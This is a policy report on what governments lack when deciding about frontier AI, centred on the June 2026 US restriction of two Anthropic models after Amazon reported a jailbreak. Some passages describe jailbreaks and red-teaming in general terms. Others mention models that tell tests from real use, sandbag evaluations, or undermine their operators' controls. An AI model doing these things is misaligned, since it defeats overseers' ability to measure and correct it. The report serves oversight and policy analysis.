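# What governments cannot see when they decide on frontier AI: gaps in safety requirements, evaluations and security testing

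## What must a government know to decide about a frontier AI model?

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It writes text and computer code, answers expert questions and, increasingly, carries out long tasks with little supervision. Private companies build nearly all frontier models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the US government helped to fund and develop earlier emerging technologies, whereas critical information about the capabilities of frontier AI is now "siloed in private companies".

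Even so, governments make decisions about individual models. In 2026, US officials delayed one model's release, barred foreigners from two others and warned network operators about discoveries that AI companies had made. Officials depend on developers for most of the facts behind such decisions. A *disclosure gap* is information that a decision-maker needs but lacks because someone else holds it, withholds it or never produced it.

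*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Further research may ease part of that dilemma, but it does not help when a company or another agency already has the missing information in its files.

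### The bodies that test and the officials who decide

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre was renamed CAISSI after President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October, but most 2026 documents use CAISI.

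The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's AI testing body. Neither AISI nor its US counterpart, CAISI, has direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, does have a statutory right to request documents and evaluate models. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026, its director has also been responsible for deciding which models count as *covered frontier models*, the category in Executive Order 14409 for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

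The people who test a model are often not the people who decide about it. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripheral to the main US decisions of the summer, although its staff seem to have tested one of the models concerned days before it went offline. Officials can therefore make a decision without facts that others in the government already have.

### Five decisions

Governments face five recurring decisions about frontier models:

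- whether to allow or delay a release;
- whether to restrict access from abroad;
- whether to buy a model for defence;
- whether to warn the operators of critical infrastructure, and of what;
- how to respond to an incident.

In the United States, the release decision is formally the developer's. The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) rules out any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing. It provides for a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. In practice, the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the framework was still unpublished. An official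 weighing a delay needs to know what new ability the release would give people, and which people would get it, as well as what testing or repairs would happen in the extra weeks, since a delay without either achieves little.

A government deciding whether to restrict foreign access to a model, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, needs to compare it with what foreigners can already use. Bengio and colleagues use the term *marginal risk* for the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing models or other technologies. If foreigners can download something nearly as capable, restricting access gains little. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that some openly downloadable models have come close to the frontier on cyber tests, but closed models remain better at the most difficult exploitation work. The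 government can study downloadable models without permission, and CAISI has assessed at least one Chinese example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Defence buyers judge the same model by different criteria. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A buyer also needs to know what the supplier will not permit, because a refusal that reassures the official responsible for a public release may be a defect to a military customer. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after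 the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian".

To warn infrastructure operators, governments need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced AI hacking capabilities would become broadly available within the year. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, observed that the agencies did not cite specific classified sources for this conclusion. Operators may learn little from a warning. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies announced discoveries by AI companies affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and added that there was no immediate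 and widespread threat. Anthropic had published a theoretical result on one family of encryption methods days earlier, but it was unclear whether the agencies meant that result. The NSA meanwhile urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, though those operators had little of the evidence behind the instruction.

Officials have the least time to decide during an incident. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for responding when AI agents undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation without being instructed to. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps including shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying government. Officials need to know what the agent did, which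 outside systems it reached and whether it has stopped. When the incident begins inside a developer's systems, officials may first hear of it from the developer or a victim.

### Five kinds of information

No single score is enough for all of these decisions, because a highly capable model can be harder to misuse than a less capable one with poor protections.

Testers know best how to produce information about capability, meaning what a model can do. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompting, time and retries, so a low score can mean either a weak model or a weak test. Bengio and colleagues note that governments and companies rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions,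 even though it is often difficult to judge whether the tests are valid. Government testers produce some of this information themselves. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, frequently on versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Agencies also hold knowledge that developers lack. For example, CSET describes evaluations of chemical and biological risk that draw on classified datasets.

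A *safeguard* is a measure that blocks or detects harmful use, such as a trained refusal, a filter or account monitoring. A *jailbreak* is a way to get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful uses, and a narrow one only a specific use, so an official who knows only that a jailbreak exists knows very little. Testers look for jailbreaks by *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The results vary with the team, its instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available, and Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low. A capability test on a model without its safeguards, however thorough, does not measure how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

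*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters and account checks. CSET judges the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state. It expects that even the option of securing some weights against state attackers could take years to develop, because it is hard to protect a model that many untrusted people are using. A sound judgement of the risk needs information from both the developer, which knows its own defences, and the intelligence agencies, which know more about the attackers. In September, the NSA (2026) and two partner agencies also warned of Chinese companies "distilling" American models, which means training their own systems on those models' outputs. Distillation requires no copy of the weights, so securing them does not prevent it.

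Many developers now sell models as agents, which take a goal and pursue it through many steps on a computer. How a model behaves when acting alone is separate from how capable it is, since a skilled agent may stay within its permissions or look for ways around them. Evidence about this behavior is fragile because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in each. Some may perform below their ability on an evaluation, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Most of the evidence about how a model behaves outside tests is in the developer's logs.

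*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. The company may run the model with wider permissions or fewer filters than any customer gets, and outsiders have few ways to observe it. The 30-day access period in the American order is counted back from a planned release to partners, not from the first internal use. The White House accord, a voluntary pact that six companies signed in September 2026, may let external auditors see part of what only the company sees now. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed to hire these auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. As of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, the Associated Press reported in ABC News'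 *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

| Information | Who normally holds it | What the decisions take from it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | The developer; government testers, for the models and fields they cover | Release: does it give users a dangerous new ability? Foreign access: does it exceed what is available elsewhere? Defence: can it do the job? Warning: which attacks will become easier, and how soon? |
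| How well its safeguards hold | The developer; outside red teams, for the attacks they have tried | Release and foreign access: how easily could a hostile user get past them? Defence: which military uses will the model refuse? |
| How well its weights are protected | The developer, on its defences; intelligence agencies, on the attackers | Foreign access: could a foreign state obtain the model anyway? Defence: could an adversary study it? Incident: has anyone taken a copy? |
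| How it behaves when acting alone | The developer, in its logs; nobody, for conditions that no one has tested | Release and defence: does it stay within its permissions? Incident: what did it do, and could it do so again? |
| How the company uses it internally | The developer, almost alone | Release: what has the company learnt from its own use? Warning: how far ahead are unreleased models? Incident: which systems could the model reach? |

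Developers put some of this information in writing. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. A *safety framework* is a developer's own policy on which capabilities trigger which protections. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a framework or a law requires more protection. A *safety case* goes further than a system card or a safety framework by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

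### Four causes of a gap

An official who lacks a fact may lack it for very different reasons. The examples that follow are invented.

The developer may know something about its model and not disclose it. For example, a company's testers might find that its new model can break into a common type of hospital software, and the company might leave the finding out of the system card.

One part of government may have information that another part needs and not share it. For example, an intelligence agency might learn that a foreign service has copied a model's weights but not tell the trade officials who are considering an export restriction on that model.

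A government may need to know something that nobody has measured. Suppose a defence ministry wants to know how an agent behaves after a week without contact with its operators, but the longest test anyone has run lasted six hours.

A government may also have a measurement but no standard to judge it against. For example, testers might find that a jailbreak works in three attempts out of a hundred, when no law, contract or company policy sets a maximum acceptable rate.

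Each cause needs a different remedy. A legal duty to disclose can require a developer to share what it knows, but it cannot produce the result of a test that nobody ran. More money for testers will not move a classified finding from one agency to another. Where there is no standard, better measurement may only sharpen the disagreement, since each side can accept the number and still differ over whether the model is safe enough.

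Gaps in what outsiders know can look alike even when their causes differ. The American threshold for covered frontier models and the EU code of practice's call for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators both leave an outsider unsure what the requirement is. In RUSI's account, access under the American order depends on a classified threshold, whereas the European code leaves "appropriate" undefined, so even an official with every relevant clearance would find no agreed meaning. A single gap can also have several causes. A developer may withhold a test result partly because no one has told it what result would count as a failure. A duty to publish would then reveal the result but would not settle how the government should respond.

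## What happened when the US restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, not to give any foreign national access to its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Commerce relaxed the order for one model on 26 June and withdrew it for both on 30 June. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

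Anthropic published long statements on 12 and 30 June. Just Security noted at the time that the government had made public neither the order nor the reason for it. The government's account comes from posts by White House adviser David Sacks, leaked letters, and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) observed in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost all of the public record was second-hand, and that much of it came from parties with an interest in how others understood the case.

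### Distrust before the release

In April, Anthropic had shared an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with 12 American technology and financial firms under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It soon added about 40 more US companies to the programme in consultation with security agencies.

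The list of members then caused friction. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* cites Wired in identifying the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it first threatened export controls over this episode, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the carrier's access without any such threat.

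The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the June release. Gizmodo advised some caution about that story because its sources were anonymous and the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon, whose warning set off the order.

Relations had already suffered from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had sought to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute led the Pentagon to declare the company a supply chain risk in March, the first such designation for a US business, and Anthropic challenged it in court. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the June order.

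### 9 June: one model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The two share one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In Fable 5, automatic filters called classifiers detect risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5. It deliberately set Fable's filters to catch many harmless requests, and said they would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Indian Express.

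Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and, eventually, probably a universal one. An administration official later complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway. That was true, but officials could have read the warning Anthropic gave at launch.

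It is harder to establish what the government had agreed to. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials several times of the planned date and that they did not object. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable. But multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear this release would be the first test case for the executive order on frontier AI that Trump had signed a week earlier (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be right, because the order's testing scheme was voluntary and Anthropic could have satisfied every request while officials still expected more.

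According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official also said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. This could mean that officials objected before 9 June. It more probably refers to the morning of 12 June, when another official said they spent hours trying to get the company to pull a model that was already public.

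### 11 June: Amazon's report reaches the Treasury

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after the release and found a way to prompt it that got past some safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

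This version, from two sources familiar with Amazon, makes the disclosure sound almost accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source in Politico who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often consult it on security risks and that it does not share the details.

It is also unclear how many findings officials had. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Fox Business reported that those companies had found a workaround themselves, but Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If the other companies were passing on their alarm about Amazon's work, officials had only one finding, which is much weaker evidence than six independent tests.

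Accounts of what the jailbreak gave access to also differ widely. Officials told Fox Business that it was the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, while sources told Axios that it was "portions" of them. Anthropic saw a handful of simple, previously known flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic showed her the report.

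### 12 June: a deadline and a letter

Officials say they spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to act. An Anthropic source says that in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic received the formal order more than four hours later, at 5:21 p.m., although some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attach the 90-minute deadline to that order. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

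The two sides disagree most sharply about what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in between. Sacks wrote in a post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, that the administration asked Amodei to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model" and he refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company at first said there was no real issue and it would do nothing. A senior official called this "recklessness" in an interview with Fox Business and claimed the company had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. Sources close to Anthropic deny nearly all of this. They say there was no retreat, executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and the company never refused to fix anything.

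Some of this conflict may arise because the two sides meant different things by refusing. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things. It may have refused to withdraw Fable on those grounds but still been willing to repair the filter. But if the 90-minute deadline is accurate, withdrawing the model was the only way to comply in time, because nobody could have trained and tested a new filter that quickly. No recording or minutes of the calls are public.

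In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The reports are compatible because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the export rule covers but apparently gave no facts showing that the models posed it. Gizmodo pointed out that he did not mention cybersecurity or the conversation with Jassy.

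Anthropic therefore had to infer which document had alarmed officials from what Amazon had sent. Its statement that night said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it "believe[d]" was the basis of the order, and had checked that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed.

Outsiders saw the letter only because Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review. Two days later, members of the House wrote to Commerce asking for the factual basis of the finding on military intelligence and an explanation of its technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

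### The report of Chinese access

On 13 June, the news site Semafor published a different explanation. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor could not say which group it was, how it got in or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls with the company.

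This claim still rests on a single anonymous source, and later accounts describe it differently. Nolan summarised it as a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, which is more specific and more alarming than the updated version of Albergotti's article. Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the outlet's earlier reporting as being about partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning the South Korean telecommunications company. The suspected intrusion and the dispute over the Glasswing list may therefore be one story. If officials had separate intelligence about a Chinese group, it would explain the letter's wording far better than Amazon's report does, but nobody has made such evidence public.

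### Two weeks of talks

Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend. On Sunday, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The controls were still in place after a meeting at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Officials still believed that people could disable some of Fable's guardrails, according to the news report *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*.

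Officials seem to have disagreed about how hard the problem was. Sacks wrote that it was serious but "should be easily resolved". In press accounts collected by Herrera and Nolan, other officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. An official had also told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Each position would require a different fix. Anthropic could repair a filter, but it could not make a model impossible to jailbreak or control how quickly federal agencies secured their networks.

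### 26 June to 1 July: the controls come off

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor reported that an annex listed more than 100 US institutions. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use the model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that all the approved organisations were American, so the allied cyber defenders cut off by the original ban were still excluded.

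Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce had thus cleared the version with fewer safeguards while the one with more safeguards stayed restricted. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, because they could check a list of named institutions but not the general public. It does not explain what had changed since 12 June. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear what steps Anthropic had taken to satisfy the government.

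Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave its fullest account of the evidence. It had run the tasks from Amazon's report on other models and compared the results:

| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Other models that could do the same, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identified a number of software vulnerabilities | "Many less capable models", including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 |
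| Wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them | Every model tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws. Its later statement acknowledged that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw (second row). Anthropic maintains that this was still routine defensive work and exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the report would have seemed less serious to someone who read only the first statement.

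The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. An exercise that eight other models can solve is easy, so it cannot show how much the jailbreak would have helped someone use Fable against a harder target. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, and its post cites no independent replication.

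Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says the few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it cannot be used to estimate how well Fable would resist a new one. The classifier also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this but did not say how many more, so users and officials cannot tell how much usefulness it gave up for the extra protection.

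Anthropic added that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeated the phrase, but also relied on Anthropic for it. The description comes from the company under restriction, and no CAISI report accompanies it to show how many attempts the researchers made, how long they spent or what failures they found.

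### Which facts were missing?

Anthropic's silence explains less of this case than the official complaints suggest. Officials learned of the jailbreak within three days of the release, and Anthropic had already warned the public to expect such findings. The clearest example of late disclosure by the company concerns the organisations it added to Glasswing, if the Post's account is right. In the decisive hours of 12 June, it was the government that withheld information. This affected the quality of its decision, because the people best placed to find an error in the evidence or repair the flaw did not know exactly what officials were relying on.

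Officials may also have failed to share information within the government. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If CAISI's researchers already thought highly of the original safeguards before 12 June, Commerce had evidence against an emergency, and the public record does not show whether Lutnick saw it. If they formed that opinion afterwards, the department acted before hearing from its own specialists. The suspicion about a China-linked group may likewise rest on agency evidence that neither Anthropic nor Congress has seen.

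Other facts were missing because nobody had yet run the tests. Every model in Anthropic's comparison was available when Jassy spoke to Bessent, and the company completed a first check by the following evening. Government testers could have run the same comparison before the order went out. Testing whether the jailbreak worked on more dangerous tasks would have taken longer, and no one has published a result.

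Even together, these facts might not have changed the decision, because the two sides were applying different tests. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, which looks at the risk a model adds, from a capability-based approach, which treats a dangerous ability as sufficient reason for control. Anthropic's comparison addresses incremental risk, while officials reasoned more from capability. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and Sacks argued that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). On that view, it matters little that weaker models could repeat Amazon's examples, because the worry is what the next user of the jailbreak might be able to do.

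The case against restricting what is already available is that it gains little and burdens American companies and their allies. The case for the capability-based test is that a government cannot recall an ability once it has spread, and the damage may be done by the time it has proof that a model offers something new. Hoefer adds that this test is much easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every other model in the world can do, and that agencies may favour it for that reason, whatever its merits.

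Neither approach settles how bad a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Officials had reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, then accepted a filter that stops one known technique more than 99% of the time. Three days earlier, Reddie (2026) had asked in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* what degree of imperfection is acceptable. Anthropic began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. On the day the controls ended, it acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

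## What can governments compel AI developers to disclose?

No US federal law requires developers to show the government a frontier model before releasing it. California and New York have passed laws requiring some reports, the European Union can demand documents and test models itself, and Britain relies on agreements with the companies. Officials therefore get very different evidence. A government that can demand an accident report may have no right to run the model that caused the accident, and a company can publish a long safety policy without handing over detailed test results.

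### The US reporting duty of 2023

The federal government once required companies training the largest models to report on them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information on what the companies were training and how they protected the work, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. The initial threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ computing operations during training.

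The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industries important to national defence, including the power to require reports, issue subpoenas and inspect records. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to compel reports from developers. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule, with quarterly reports and 30 days to answer follow-up questions, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His administration called the reporting duty overly burdensome, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

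The duty gave officials only the results of the developer's own tests. It did not entitle them to run the model or block a release over a bad result.

A future president could use the Defense Production Act again if Congress keeps renewing its main powers, which expire periodically. The Act works best for obtaining facts that a company already has on file. It is much less clear that officials could use it to test a model themselves or to make a company run a new test. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both, but only the prison term would deter a company with billions in revenue. Opponents of the 2023 duty argued that Congress wrote the Act to mobilise industry for defence, not to supervise commercial software, and a new demand would probably face the same argument in court.

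### What Order 14409 asks for

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 does not require developers to report. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government up to 30 days' early access, and help choose the trusted partners, according to the order's text in the Federal Register. The order sets no penalty for a developer that never asks for a designation or refuses access.

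The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. A mandatory scheme could also have the last two problems, but the first arises because participation is optional.

Developers still have reasons to join. The law firm Skadden advises in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, obtain federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary terms could become a standard of care if most of the industry accepts them. A developer that doesn't want government business has less to lose by staying out.

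### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

Before the framework existed, a request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 had already raised the question of how voluntary such cooperation is. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The two Anthropic models that Commerce restricted earlier that month were already in use.

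OpenAI began the limited preview the next day with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected the government to approve each customer individually or limit the number to around 20.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. Axios reported that the government approved the participants, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Roytburg and Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that it sent names and the government gave feedback. If officials only comment on the list, the company still chooses its customers, but if it will not serve anyone they object to, their feedback works as a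 veto.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, other users and partners abroad. It did not want the process to become "the long-term default". The company said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, did not reach the "critical" cyber threshold in its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

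CAISI then ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases.

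The official was right about the text of the order. But OpenAI had limited a product for nearly two weeks in a way it openly opposed, and Commerce's controls on Anthropic's models were still in force when OpenAI agreed to the limits. None of these accounts mentions a threat to treat OpenAI the same way, though the company hardly needed one to see the risk of refusing.

Informal pressure got officials the model, extra time to test it and access to people who understood it, none of which the 2023 duty had guaranteed. But the process had no published rules. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the government's use of existing powers "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and cite critics who worry that companies cannot appeal decisions that go against them. Order 14409 still does not set how long the partner stage, the one in dispute for GPT-5.6,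 may last or who decides when it ends.

### What export control law can extract

Export control law gives Commerce firmer powers, but it is mainly meant to regulate who receives a technology. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the June directive to Anthropic applied even to the company's foreign employees. A developer under such a directive must know who its users are and whether customers' software passes foreign users' requests to the restricted model.

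The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the Commerce Department demand records and subpoena testimony from people subject to the controls. A company applying for a licence must describe the product, who will receive it and how it will be used. Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. These powers cover records connected with export controls, which in principle include records of what a controlled model can do, but they do not give officials a general right to test every new model.

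A restriction can still bring out information indirectly, because a company that wants it lifted has to persuade officials. During the June dispute, Anthropic compared its model with others and trained a new filter, which CAISI tested. The problem with export controls as a source of evidence is that officials got much of this information only after cutting off the model's users.

### Bills in Congress

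By 1 December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the main proposals to make frontier developers file reports or submit to testing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

One proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward in June. It combined transparency rules and security testing with a three-year block on state rules. On 23 July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the company:

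- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on its capabilities, uses and risks when deploying it, and would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce.
- A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would publish a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
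- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time.

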